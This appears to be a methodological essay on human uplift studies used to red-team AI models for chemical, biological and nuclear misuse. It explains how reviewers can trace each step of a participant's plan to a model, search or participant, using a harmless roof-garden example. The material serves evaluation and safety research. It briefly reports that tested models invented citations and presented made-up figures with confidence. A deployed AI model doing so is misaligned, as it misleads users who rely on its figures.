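# Tracing which model, search or tool supplied each step of a red team's plan

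## What a red-team study compares, and what tracing its steps adds

A red team plays the adversary so that defenders can learn from the attempt. AI developers and government institutes use red teams to find out whether a model would help someone do serious harm, and the more rigorous form of the exercise is a controlled experiment. Researchers recruit participants and either assign them a role, such as a lone attacker with a small budget, and ask for a written plan, or set them a harmless stand-in task in a laboratory or on a computer. Some participants have only the internet, while others also have an AI model. Specialists then score the results, usually without knowing which participants had the model. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls such experiments "human uplift studies", whether or not the task is harmful.

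In a red-team study, an arm is a group of participants who all get the same access. Uplift is the difference in success or quality between the arm with AI access and the arm without it, and it can be zero or negative. A critical step is one without which the plan or task would fail. The choice of materials may be critical, while a cover story that nobody will check probably is not. The source of a step is whatever supplied its content, which could be a model, a search result, a paper, a software tool or something the participant already knew. Some studies keep a log, a time-stamped record of each participant's chats, searches, opened pages, tool calls and notebook entries. A reviewer assigns credit to a source after reading the log and judging that the source supplied a given step, wholly or in part.

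OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus its model GPT-4, and gave everyone five research tasks that followed the stages of an attack. An outside specialist who didn't know which participants had GPT-4 scored the answers against a rubric. The uplift is the difference in scores between those with GPT-4 and those without. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, it was 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither was statistically significant. The rubric accounted for critical steps by giving participants who missed a preliminary step no credit for more advanced steps in the same category, because the early failure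 would have stopped everything after it.

In a later Amazon study, reported by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 527 non-specialists planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with only the internet. Another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on one day and used it to revise the same plan on another. This design gives one estimate of the model's effect on writing a plan from scratch and another of its effect on improving an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale and appeared in both estimates. Only the gain for radiological plans met all three criteria.

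Uplift is always relative to what the comparison group had. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which a small number of novices worked on a plan, some with a pre-release version of Beam and the others with an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison is useful before a release because it measures what Beam would add to a world that already has Kimi K3, but it does not measure what either model adds beyond a search engine.

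### What an average leaves out

The statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), set out why a comparison between arms cannot speak for any one participant. Take a participant u. Write Y(u, t) for the score u would get with the model and Y(u, c) for the score u would get without it. The effect of the model on u is the difference between them:

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Nobody can observe both scores, because u does the task under one condition or the other. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A randomised trial gets round it by giving up on the individual. Chance decides who gets the model, so each arm's average is a fair estimate of how everyone would have done under that condition, and the gap between the two averages estimates the average effect:

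T = E[Y(u, t)] − E[Y(u, c)]

T is a real causal quantity, and a trial can estimate it well. But suppose six in ten teams succeed in each arm, so the uplift is zero. The model may have made no difference to any team, or it may have helped three in ten succeed and caused another three in ten, who would have succeeded alone, to fail. Statisticians can put limits on how many teams fall into each group, but the two success rates do not determine the exact number. Holland writes that when effects vary a lot between units and we are interested in a particular unit, "T may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". In the Beam trial, one participant's result was a marked outlier, and that is surely the person a safety team would most like to understand.

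In Amazon's revision group, the same people worked without the model and then with it. Holland explains that such a design must assume, above all, that the earlier trial has no lasting effect on the unit. That holds for a light switch but not for a person who spent six hours on the same plan the day before. No group came back to revise without the model, so the revision estimate mixes the model's help with the effect of four more hours of work.

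A further difficulty, which matters more for tracing, is that the arm with AI nearly always has the internet too, and participants increasingly have several models at once. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices in the AI condition could move freely between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a research agent and ordinary search. The odds of a correct answer were about four times higher with AI, and adjusted accuracy rose from roughly 5% to over 17%. Because the study measured the effect of all these tools together, the result doesn't show whether one model produced most of the gain or whether the gain came from checking one model against another. About half of the AI users voiced uncertainty when they compared the models' answers.

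One study gives a good reason not to take participants' word for where their success came from. Zhang and colleagues' novices most often rated conceptual explanations and information retrieval as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. But in an analysis of their written answers, AI access raised the rate of major error correction by 37 percentage points and made no significant difference to independent explanation or research. The interval around the 37 is very wide (6 to 67), and a language model did the coding, so it would be rash to conclude that error correction was the true driver.

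Scoring tends to remove the evidence of sources in a plan. Before Amazon's graders saw a plan, facilitators deleted phrases such as "the LLM told me..." so that the graders could not guess which arm of the study it came from. The graders were also told to lower the score for errors without reporting which steps were wrong or why. Both choices are right for a fair comparison between arms, but they leave the logs, 6,829 conversations in this case, as the main place to look for where a step came from.

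### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Whether access to a model raises success on average is a question about the effect of a cause, while whether the model produced a particular team's success is a question about the cause of an effect. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) traces this distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843. Much of the confusion about red-team results comes from answering one question with evidence for the other.

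Holland thought that a theory of causation should begin with the effects of causes, because those have a precise definition, the difference above. The cause of a given effect is always open to revision. We say that bacteria cause disease until someone finds that the toxins they produce do it, and then that certain chemical reactions lie behind the toxins. Crediting a step to a source has the same weakness. A reviewer might credit a chatbot with a team's choice of materials, but a closer look could show that the chatbot was paraphrasing a review article, and that the team only thought to ask because one member remembered a term from a college course. The original credit was not exactly false, but the reviewer had stopped tracing at a convenient point.

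Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why Ask Why?*, see more value in questions about causes. They call "what if" questions "forward" and "why" questions "reverse", and they agree that a reverse question "does not in general have a well-defined answer", even with all possible data. It is useful because it points to something the current model of the world fails to explain. When an unexpected cluster of cancers appears in one town, for example, people ask why, and researchers then test possible causes, such as a local pollutant, by asking "what if" questions, which can have answers.

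Gelman and Imbens also point out that a question about a past event counts as forward if it concerns a defined treatment, which makes much of step tracing defensible. "Why did this team succeed?" is too open-ended, but "Would this team have chosen workable materials if it had had a search engine and no model?" specifies the step, the suspected source and the alternative. The alternative is necessary because, on Holland's account, an effect exists only relative to another condition. A model may look indispensable compared with a library card and redundant compared with last year's model. Nobody observed what would have happened under the alternative, so a reviewer can only argue for an answer from the log and later tests, and that answer is less certain than a well-run trial's estimate of an average effect.

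### Consulted, supplied, needed

Reports of red-team work often treat three different claims as interchangeable. For example, a hypothetical team might have to choose materials for its plan.

- **The source was consulted.** The team asked a chatbot which materials to use, read the reply and then went with a suggestion from a textbook.
- **The source supplied the step.** The team asked the chatbot which materials to use and copied its suggestion into the plan.
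- **The step needed the source.** The team copied the chatbot's suggestion into the plan, and with only a search engine it would not have found a workable choice in the time allowed.

A log is almost enough on its own to prove that the team consulted a model, search or tool. To show that the source supplied a step, a reviewer has to match the content of the reply to the step, and check that the reply came first and that the idea wasn't already in someone's notes. A log can't show whether the team needed the source, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

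The claim that the chatbot supplied a step and the claim that the step needed the chatbot can each be true without the other. The chatbot may supply a step that the first page of search results would have supplied just as well, in which case the step did not need the chatbot. Or the chatbot may give the team only the right technical term, which the team then searches for, finding a paper that supplies the step. The content is then attributed to the paper, though the team would never have found the paper without the chatbot.

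Amazon's figures show that a model can supply instruction without providing material uplift. A keyword test found that the model had given scientific or technical instruction for at least 96% of the model-assisted plans in every domain, and specialists rated between 19% and 69% of the plans, depending on the domain, as reflecting expert-level instruction. Yet in three of the four domains, the plans did not improve enough to meet Gupta and colleagues' test for material uplift. The internet may have served most of those teams about as well, or the teams may have had good advice and failed to use it. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but reading the logs might.

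### Who wants answers about single steps

Developers want to trace the steps of a plan because they have to decide what to block. After the radiological result, Gupta and colleagues' first recommendation was to investigate "why and where the model provided generative uplift". Amazon then trained the model against the specific ways it had helped, updated its content filter and retested until the model fell below the thresholds. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes Anthropic's own trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan. Those with an unguarded version of Claude made far fewer critical failures than those with only the internet. Anthropic's safeguard is a set of classifiers that block a narrow class of information. A count of failures avoided shows that the model helped, but choosing a class that is both narrow and correct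 requires knowing which answers helped.

Evaluators want step-level evidence when a trial finds no benefit from AI. On one of Zhang and colleagues' problem sets, novices without AI did as well as those with it (0.58 against 0.53). The likely reason is that the researchers had given both groups the key published paper, so nobody had to search for it. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot also found no uplift, but there the internet-only participants did surprisingly well on every task, so the model had little room to help. A null result can also hide partial progress. In a study of 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz (2026) found no significant difference between those with and without AI in how many finished a laboratory workflow, although those with AI were more likely to complete its intermediate steps.

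The EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, and laws in California and New York require developers to report their evaluations publicly. The thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks often count only help beyond what public sources already give. An official judging whether a model crossed such a threshold will want to know whether the decisive content was already on a public web page. If it was, the case against the model would be weaker but would not be settled, because a novice might not have found the page.

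The published evidence for this is thin. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier human studies from 2023 to 2026, including RAND's 2024 comparison of attack plans, and half of the ten had 15 or fewer participants or teams. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports few public attempts of any kind in real laboratories. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people running them, and seven of these dealt with misuse. Nine of the 16 had been published, and three probably never will be, for commercial or security reasons. Published accounts also leave out a lot. One interviewee complained that a reader of a developer's model report often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

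## Choosing the critical steps and recording the work

Researchers can trace a step only if they have defined it and recorded the work behind it, and they have to arrange both before the first participant starts. They should define the steps first, because reviewers who list the critical steps after learning which teams succeeded will tend to list whatever those teams did. If a successful team relied on a chatbot, the chatbot's suggestions will look critical, and nobody will think to list a step that every team got right unaided.

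One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, how well its task represents the real-world one. The same researcher thought that writing down in advance what the results would imply would help people interpret them later. Likewise, specialists should agree on the list of steps before the study starts, and the designers should then date it and stop editing it.

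Suppose a team of two has three hours to plan a vegetable garden on a school's flat roof. The task sheet gives the roof's load limit, 150 kilograms per square metre, and the date in late June when term ends. The exercise's designers might choose five critical steps and define what counts as completing each.

| Step | The step is complete when the plan includes |
|---|---|
| 1. Weight | the weight of the beds when wet, correctly worked out and under the limit |
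| 2. Choice of materials | a growing mix that is light enough and that vegetables will grow in |
| 3. Watering | a method that waters the beds for a week with nobody there |
| 4. Choice of crops | at least three crops that the school can harvest before term ends |
| 5. Wind | a way to hold the beds down without piercing the roof's waterproof layer |

These rules specify a result and leave the method open, because a rule that required a drip line on a timer would fail a team that found another good way to water the beds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of its new model Claude Mythos 5.1, gives a real example of a faulty completion rule. The scoring for one automated biology task could reject workable designs and pass unworkable ones, and Anthropic plans to drop the task.

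The rules also have to cover steps that depend on one another. OpenAI withholds credit for later steps after an early miss. That makes sense for a score, but a reviewer tracing sources still wants to know whether the participant got the later step right, and who or what supplied it. It is better to mark every step as complete or incomplete first and apply any penalty afterwards.

Some teams will take a route the designers did not foresee. If a team hung its garden on the school's walls, for example, the weight and wind steps would be irrelevant. The researcher who wanted expectations written down in advance also warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on the others. Designers can prepare a separate list of steps for each likely route and let graders add a step later, as long as they mark it as a late addition.

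### Coarse lists and fine lists

Several of the researchers in those interviews recommended measuring sub-tasks, because a long task that few people finish otherwise yields little information. A trial in the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 helps with the question of how far to divide the task, because its rubric contained both a coarse list and a fine one. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the literature. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. The model wrote five more protocols by itself.

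Graders marked the protocols out of 96 points. The rubric included 18 "critical-failure gates", mistakes that would each guarantee that the whole procedure failed. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best still had two critical failures.

A plan can look mostly right and still be useless if it fails one gate. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, so they passed about 76% of the 18 gates. If failures were independent, a protocol would have less than a 1% chance (0.76^18) of passing them all. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable, but even at 1.8, only about 15% of protocols would have no critical failure. These figures are rough because a weak participant tends to make several failures, so they aren't independent.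 But they do suggest that reviewers with limited time should trace the gates first.

If the list of steps is too coarse, a single step can combine contributions from several sources. In the garden plan, a model might name the ingredients of the growing mix, a web page might give the proportions, and a participant might decide how deep to fill the beds. A reviewer who has to name one source for "choice of materials" will be wrong about part of it.

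A fine list keeps more detail than a coarse one but doesn't show which steps matter most. Suppose the designers split the choice of materials into five items (ingredients, proportions, depth, quantity and supplier) and leave wind as one. If a single chatbot reply supplied all five and a participant supplied the wind step, the chatbot would get credit for five items out of six. On a coarse list, with materials as one item, it would get credit for one out of two. The log is the same in both cases, so anyone who reports the percentage of steps a model supplied should also publish the list.

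Lists that break the work into small steps also favour long answers. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long automated virology task, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small sub-steps that the rubric rewarded, and did not think Mythos 5 was less capable.

Finer tracing also takes more of the reviewers' time. For the 33 protocols in the April trial, tracing 18 gates would take 594 judgements and tracing 96 separate points would take more than 3,000, not counting checks of colleagues' work. A reasonable compromise is to assign credit for the critical steps and use the finer items as notes on what each step contained.

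### A rubric scores steps without sourcing them

The best-known use of a step rubric is in Anthropic's trials, where participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists one such trial at Anthropic and none at the other six. Anthropic ran it with groups of 8 to 10 contractors. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on key steps of the pathway, giving each plan a score and a count of critical failures.

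Neither number depends on where a step came from. In the April trial, a step that passed could have come from the model, from a page the model found with the search tools Anthropic had given it, from the participant's own searching, or from the participant's doctoral training. The rubric gives the same mark in each case.

In Anthropic's expert red-team exercises, experts develop a scenario with the model and then rate its uplift from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. In the September exercise, two chemists rated the model's help as equivalent to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0. Each rating covers a whole scenario, so a reviewer needs the log to see which steps the model supplied.

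### What to record

Each kind of record has different gaps, which is the main reason to keep more than one kind.

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts | Prompts and replies, word for word | Which parts of a reply the participant read or believed |
| Search queries | What the participant was looking for, and when | Answers that the participant read on the results page without clicking |
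| Pages opened | The address and time of each visit | How much the participant read, and the original text if the page later changes |
| Tool calls | What the participant put into the software and what came out | Why the participant chose those inputs |
| Notebooks | Ideas in the participant's own words, including ideas that came from no screen | Anything the participant didn't bother to write down |
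| Version history of the plan | When the wording of each step first appeared, and how it changed | Where the wording came from |
| Screen recording | Scrolling, copying and switching between windows | Phones, books and conversation |
| Think-aloud, in which participants talk as they work | Reasons, doubts and rejected ideas | Thoughts that people don't voice, and how they would have worked in silence |
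| Debriefs | Earlier knowledge, and reading or talk that other records missed | Whatever the participant has forgotten or has since talked themselves into |

For a written plan, the most valuable records are usually the version history, which shows when a step appeared, and the chat transcripts, which contain the text that may have supplied it. Saving a copy of each page a participant opens takes little effort and prevents later arguments among reviewers about what the page contained. Screen recordings capture details that no other record does, but somebody has to watch them, so it makes sense to reserve them for disputed steps.

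All of these records need a common clock. A chat service may record times in one time zone, a browser in another, and a participant may write times by hand from a watch. The simplest way to align them is for participants to enter the same code word in every record at the start and end of the session. Suppose the code word appears at 14:07 in the notebook and at 14:03 in the chat log. The notebook's clock is four minutes ahead of the chat log's, so a note marked 14:06 was written at 14:02, before a chat reply that arrived at 14:04. Using the uncorrected times, reviewers would place the note after the reply and wrongly credit the model with the participant's idea. Where two entries are closer together than the likely clock error, reviewers should leave their order undecided.

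The log is harder to read when participants paste one model's answer into another and ask for an opinion, because the second model's reply then contains content from the first. Reviewers can trace that content to its source only if the log includes every conversation in full and identifies the model and version used in each. The version matters because a provider can change a model partway through a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer use the old version.

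The log should also include refusals, crashes and error messages, since a step may be missing from a plan because a tool broke. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an example from Anthropic's November system card. Teams that worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's ability.

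#### Agents that search for themselves

An AI agent that can search the web may run several searches and open a dozen pages to answer one question from a participant. If the log records only the agent's reply, a reviewer may credit the model with something it copied from a public web page.

Citations in the reply are not enough to establish where a step came from. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5 for Anthropic found invented citations and data. The chemists among them found that the model presented figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, interpolated them or made them up, and that they could tell which only by working the figures out again independently. The log therefore needs the agent's own trace, including its queries, the pages it opened and the text it retrieved. Not every chat product lets researchers export this trace, so it is worth checking before the study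 begins.

#### Talk and invisible reading

In one of Anthropic's June trials, each of five teams had a biologist, an operations specialist and an expert user of language models. Suppose the biologist on such a team mentions an idea out loud, the model expert types it in as a question, and the model replies with three polished paragraphs. Someone reading the transcript could easily credit the model with the idea. Reviewers should therefore read the prompts for content as carefully as the replies, and the log should include the team's conversation, either recorded by microphone or held in a shared text channel. Even a prompt that doesn't contain the answer may reflect expertise. In Anthropic's September exercise, staff scientists found that they had to draw on their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful information out of the model.

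Some sources never get recorded, because a participant may look at a phone during a break, remember an article from last year or ask a friend. In the internet-only arm these sources may include AI, because participants can get a chatbot far more easily than patients in a clinical trial can get the drug under test. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, and offering an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Amnesties are especially useful for tracing, because an admission can identify a source missing from the log. The designers should also decide whether to block the AI-written answers that many search engines now place above their results.

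Before participants get access to any model, search or tool, researchers can record what they already know by asking them to write for ten minutes about how they would approach the task. The question should be open, because a list of the critical steps would reveal much of the plan. Ideas that participants write down at this stage almost certainly didn't come from the model, but they may also have known things they left out, since people recognise far more than they can recall.

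### Participants' own accounts

A debrief is sometimes the only evidence of which source supplied a step, but it can be wrong. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source software developers, randomly choosing for each task whether they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had sped them up by 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

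The slowdown finding is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. The 2025 trial's lasting result is the size of the gap between what skilled people believed about their own work and their measured times.

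The second trial also had trouble measuring time. Developers recorded their own time, and some found this difficult when they used agents because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. METR considers the times unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. If a developer starts an agent on one task at 10:00, works on another task until 10:40, and then spends ten minutes checking the agent's work, the first task took either fifty minutes or ten, depending on whether the agent's running time counts.

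Participants don't always read an agent's answer as soon as it is ready, which confuses the order of events in a red-team log. If an answer is ready at 10:05 but goes unread until 10:40, anything the participant writes in between came from elsewhere. A good log records both when the answer was ready and when the participant opened it. Screen recordings are the most dependable way to get the second time.

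Red-team participants often make a stronger claim than the developers did, that the model was necessary. In the September exercise, biologists worked with experts in language models on a defensive problem in crop disease, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. In the two November exercises that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 said they could not have finished without it in the 16 hours available. These participants had not done the same task without the model, so their claims are estimates. They may well be right. Graders estimated that reproducing the November teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days.

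People may be least reliable at judging a model's help in the areas they know least. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, and one cautioned that this might partly reflect how hard it is to spot errors outside one's own field. The non-expert teams in Anthropic's June trial reported moderate to high uplift on most steps and the least on acquisition and production. Their ratings gave reviewers a good idea of which parts of the logs to read first, but do not establish that the model supplied those steps correctly, or at all.

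Participants are more believable when they recall an event ("I read that in a book last year") than when they guess how they would have done without a model ("I could never have done it alone"). Interviewers get better answers if they ask soon after each step and keep the question narrow, such as where a particular figure came from. They should ask before showing participants the log, then show it and write down any change in the answer. Teammates should answer separately.

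### An example log

Ana and Ben are the team planning the roof garden. Ana uses Model A, which has no web access. Ben uses Model B, which can search by itself. Ana and Ben can also search the web themselves and run a load calculator, a small program that works out the weight of a planted bed. They sit in separate rooms and talk through a shared text channel, which contains no messages about wind. The researchers aligned the clocks, and the times below are the adjusted ones.

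| Time | Record | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:50 | Notebook, before access | Ben | "Don't drill into a flat roof. Strap the beds together so their own weight holds them." |
| 12:50 | Notebook, before access | Ana | "Lettuce? Needs sun. No idea about weight." |
| 13:06 | Chat, Model A | Ana | Asks where to start. Reply: work out how much the beds weigh when wet, using a load calculator. |
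| 13:14 | Tool call | Ana | Load calculator, garden soil 20 cm deep: 340 kg per square metre, over the limit. |
| 13:21 | Chat, Model A | Ana | Asks for a lighter mix. Reply: three parts expanded clay to one part compost, 12 cm deep. |
| 13:25 | Tool call | Ana | Load calculator, new mix: 130 kg per square metre, under the limit. |
| 13:30 | Plan, version 2 | Ana | Steps 1 and 2 appear, with the new mix and its weight. |
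| 13:38 | Chat, Model B | Ben | Asks how to water the beds for a week with nobody there. |
| 13:39 | Agent trace, Model B | Model B | Two web searches; opens a gardening charity's guide to drip watering. |
| 13:42 | Chat, Model B | Ben | Reply: a drip line on a battery timer, ten minutes every morning. |
| 13:50 | Plan, version 3 | Ben | Step 3 appears, with the drip line and timer. |
| 14:05 | Chat, Model A | Ana | Asks which crops to grow. Reply: tomatoes, courgettes and beans. |
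| 14:12 | Search | Ana | "vegetables ready to harvest by end of June" |
| 14:13 | Page opened | Ana | A seed company's planting calendar. |
| 14:24 | Plan, version 4 | Ana | Step 4 appears: radishes, lettuce and spring onions. |
| 14:30–14:52 | None | Both | Break. No entries. |
| 15:02 | Chat, Model A | Ana | Asks how to stop the beds blowing away. Reply: strap them together and do not drill into the roof. |
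| 15:06 | Plan, version 5 | Ana | Step 5 appears, in nearly the same words as the reply. |
| 16:05 | Debrief | Ana | Credits Model A with the wind step. |
| 16:15 | Debrief | Ben | Says that he told Ana about the straps during the break, and that he learned the method in a summer job with a roofer. |

A grader who sees only the final plan will mark all five steps complete. The log shows a likely source for each step, and more than one for some. It doesn't cover the 22-minute break, which Ana and Ben spent in the same corridor with nobody recording, so only their own accounts can show whether Ben mentioned the straps before Ana asked Model A.

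## Tracing one step to its source

Nobody can rerun Ana and Ben's afternoon without Model A, so a reviewer who wants to know where their wind step came from has to work from the traces the afternoon left. Social scientists call this process tracing, which means inferring what caused the outcome of a single case from evidence about the sequence of events within it. They use it to study wars, treaties and tax reforms, which happen once and have no control group.

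In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) suggests starting with a timeline, because an account of how one event led to another fails if it describes the events badly. In a red-team study, a log with corrected timestamps already provides that timeline.

### Four tests of a clue

*Process Tracing*, a 2015 handbook edited by Bennett and Checkel, describes four kinds of test that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named in 1997. The tests differ in whether failing one rules out a hypothesis and whether passing one is enough to establish it.

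Van Evera illustrates four tests of a hypothesis with examples from crime. Whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the murder is a hoop test. A suspect who wasn't there is ruled out, but many innocent people were there too. A smoking gun in the suspect's hand is strong evidence of guilt, but its absence doesn't clear the suspect, because murderers hide guns. A bank camera that records the robbers' faces is doubly decisive because it implicates the guilty and clears everyone else. A clue that can neither establish guilt nor rule it out is a straw in the wind.

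| Test | Must a true hypothesis pass? | Is passing enough? | Example from the roof garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | *Model A supplied the wind step.* Ana had already asked Model A for help three times, so asking it was a habit. |
| Hoop | Yes | No | *Model A supplied the crops.* The crops in the plan must be among those in its reply. None of them is, so the hypothesis fails. |
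| Smoking gun | No | Yes | *Model A supplied the growing mix.* Suppose the reply had named a product that doesn't exist, and the plan named it too. |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | *Ana copied the wording of the wind step from Model A.* An unbroken recording of her screen would show whether she did. |

The most useful hoop test for a log checks order, since a model cannot be the source of a detail that was in the participant's notebook before the chat. Ana wrote "Lettuce?" at 12:50, before she had access to anything, so she did not get that idea from Model A or the seed company's calendar, although she may have learned from the calendar that lettuce would be ready before term ended. The test applies to one person at a time. Ben's notebook had the straps at 12:50, so neither model gave him that idea, but Ana, working in another room, could still have got it from Model A two hours later.

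Errors are the best evidence of a step's source because a peculiar mistake has few possible origins, while a correct fact could have come from almost anywhere. For example, Anthropic's testers found invented citations in one model's answers, and a plan that cites a nonexistent article almost certainly took the reference from a model. A plan without such mistakes may still have drawn on a model, since many replies contain none and a careful participant would have removed any that appeared.

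A single clue is rarely doubly decisive, but Collier shows how weaker ones can add up to the same result. His teaching example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies of a blow to the head. Hoop tests clear the two human suspects, one of whom is the trainer. That leaves the horse, against which Holmes has little more than straw-in-the-wind evidence. Most people would not think of the horse as a suspect, and the method works only if the list of suspects is complete.

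The labels are less firm than the table suggests. Collier calls them "a useful heuristic" that researchers should not take rigidly. In the story, the surgical knife the dead trainer was carrying is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if such a knife is extraordinary, but a straw in the wind if it is only somewhat unusual. Mahoney, another political scientist, writes that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind whenever there is considerable doubt about them. The same ambiguity applies to the recipe for Ana's growing mix, which appears in Model A's reply and nine minutes later in her plan. If the recipe is odd, the match alone is nearly enough to identify the source. If every roof-gardening site recommends it, the match is weaker evidence, and the reviewer has to rely on the order of events.

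### Following the wind step

The reviewer should list every candidate source before reading the log closely. Bennett and Checkel warn against giving one explanation a "first mover advantage", where the researcher traces a favoured explanation in detail and considers others only for what it cannot explain. In a study about AI, the favoured explanation is nearly always that the model supplied the step. For the wind step, the candidates are Model A, Model B, a web page, Ben, Ana's own knowledge, and something outside the log, such as a page on Ana's phone.

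The reviewer then writes down what the log should contain for each possible source. If Ana got the method from Model A, it should appear in one of the model's replies before it appears in the plan, and her prompt should ask for a method without naming one. If she got it from Ben, he should have known it beforehand, the two should have had a chance to talk, and her prompt might well mention straps.

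An investigator can hold every candidate to the same standard without spending the same time on each. The log has no exchange with Model B about wind and no search about it, so the investigator can rule out Model B and the searches within a minute. Ana's own knowledge is unlikely to be the source, because her early notes don't mention wind and she asked Model A an open question. That leaves Model A, Ben and the unlogged page.

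To trace the step, the reviewer looks for the first appearance of the detail that completes it, here a way to hold the beds down without piercing the roof's waterproof layer. This detail first appears in Ben's notebook at 12:50, then in Model A's reply at 15:02, then in the plan at 15:06. A keyword search for "wind" would miss Ben's note, which doesn't contain the word, so the reviewer has to search for the idea.

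How far back to trace a step is a matter of judgement. Bennett and Checkel concede that critics can attack any starting point as too early or too late, and one of their suggestions is to start when a key actor gains new information or abilities. In a red-team study, that is when participants get access to the models, searches and tools. Anything they already knew counts as their own, so if Ben supplied a method he learned from a roofer he once worked for, the source is Ben.

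**Checking that it reached the plan.** Model A's tomatoes, courgettes and beans appeared only in the chat. The straps reached the plan in version 5, which has a wind step that version 4 lacks.

**Looking for marks of origin.** The wind step is worded almost the same as Model A's reply, so the sentence almost certainly came from there, but the idea may not have. If Ben had just told Ana about the straps, she could still have asked the chatbot and pasted in its tidier version. An unusual detail in both the reply and the plan, such as an odd strap width, would be better evidence of where the idea came from, but the log has none.

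**Looking for evidence that favours a rival.** The corridor break ended ten minutes before Ana asked Model A, and the text channel contains no messages about wind. According to Bennett's account in the handbook's appendix, whether missing evidence matters depends on whether the event would have left a trace, whether anyone would have kept it, and how hard the researcher looked. Ana and Ben would have talked in the corridor rather than typed, so the reviewer should expect to find no messages about wind whether or not Ben mentioned the straps. If they had spent the whole afternoon in separate rooms, the lack of messages would nearly have ruled Ben out as the source.

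The debriefs conflict. Bennett and Checkel advise weighing what people say against their motives for saying it, and they note that a statement against the speaker's interest is more convincing. Ben gains a little credit from his story. But his notebook, which he wrote before he had any reason to claim credit, shows that he knew the method, though not whether he passed it on.

The reviewer might record the verdict on this step as "Wording from Model A, near certain. Method from Model A or Ben, about even. Ask Ana what she and Ben discussed in the break." The reviewer should keep the question that open, because mentioning straps might plant the memory. If Ana volunteers that Ben told her about them, contradicting her own debrief, that would be stronger evidence than anything Ben can say.

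The entry should also include the log lines behind it. Fairfield (2015) admires the political scientist Elisabeth Wood's work on democratisation for this kind of openness. Wood quotes at length the business leaders whose change of mind she is trying to explain, and says why the evidence does not fit alternative explanations. An inconclusive verdict is acceptable, since the last of Bennett and Checkel's ten best practices is to remember that good process tracing is not always conclusive.

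### Putting numbers on the clues

"About even" needs some support, and Bayes's rule can supply it. In a 2019 addendum, Collier describes his four tests as an initial framing and recommends using them with Bayesian tools, which treat a clue's strength as a matter of degree. For two rival sources, A and B, the rule is:

P(A | clue) / P(B | clue) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(clue | A) / P(clue | B)]

The left side is the odds on A after seeing the clue. The right side is the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if A is true than if B is true. To estimate each likelihood, the reviewer assumes that hypothesis is true and asks how surprising the clue would be.

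Suppose Ana got the method from either Model A or Ben, with even odds at the start. The first clue is in the chat, where Ana asked an open question and got the method back four minutes before it entered the plan. If Model A was the source, an exchange like this almost certainly took place, so the likelihood of seeing it is 0.9, which allows for a gap in the log. If Ben was the source, the likelihood is perhaps 0.2, because someone who had just heard about straps would more probably have written them straight into the plan or asked whether they were safe. The odds are now 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1, in favor of Model A, which is a probability of 0.82.

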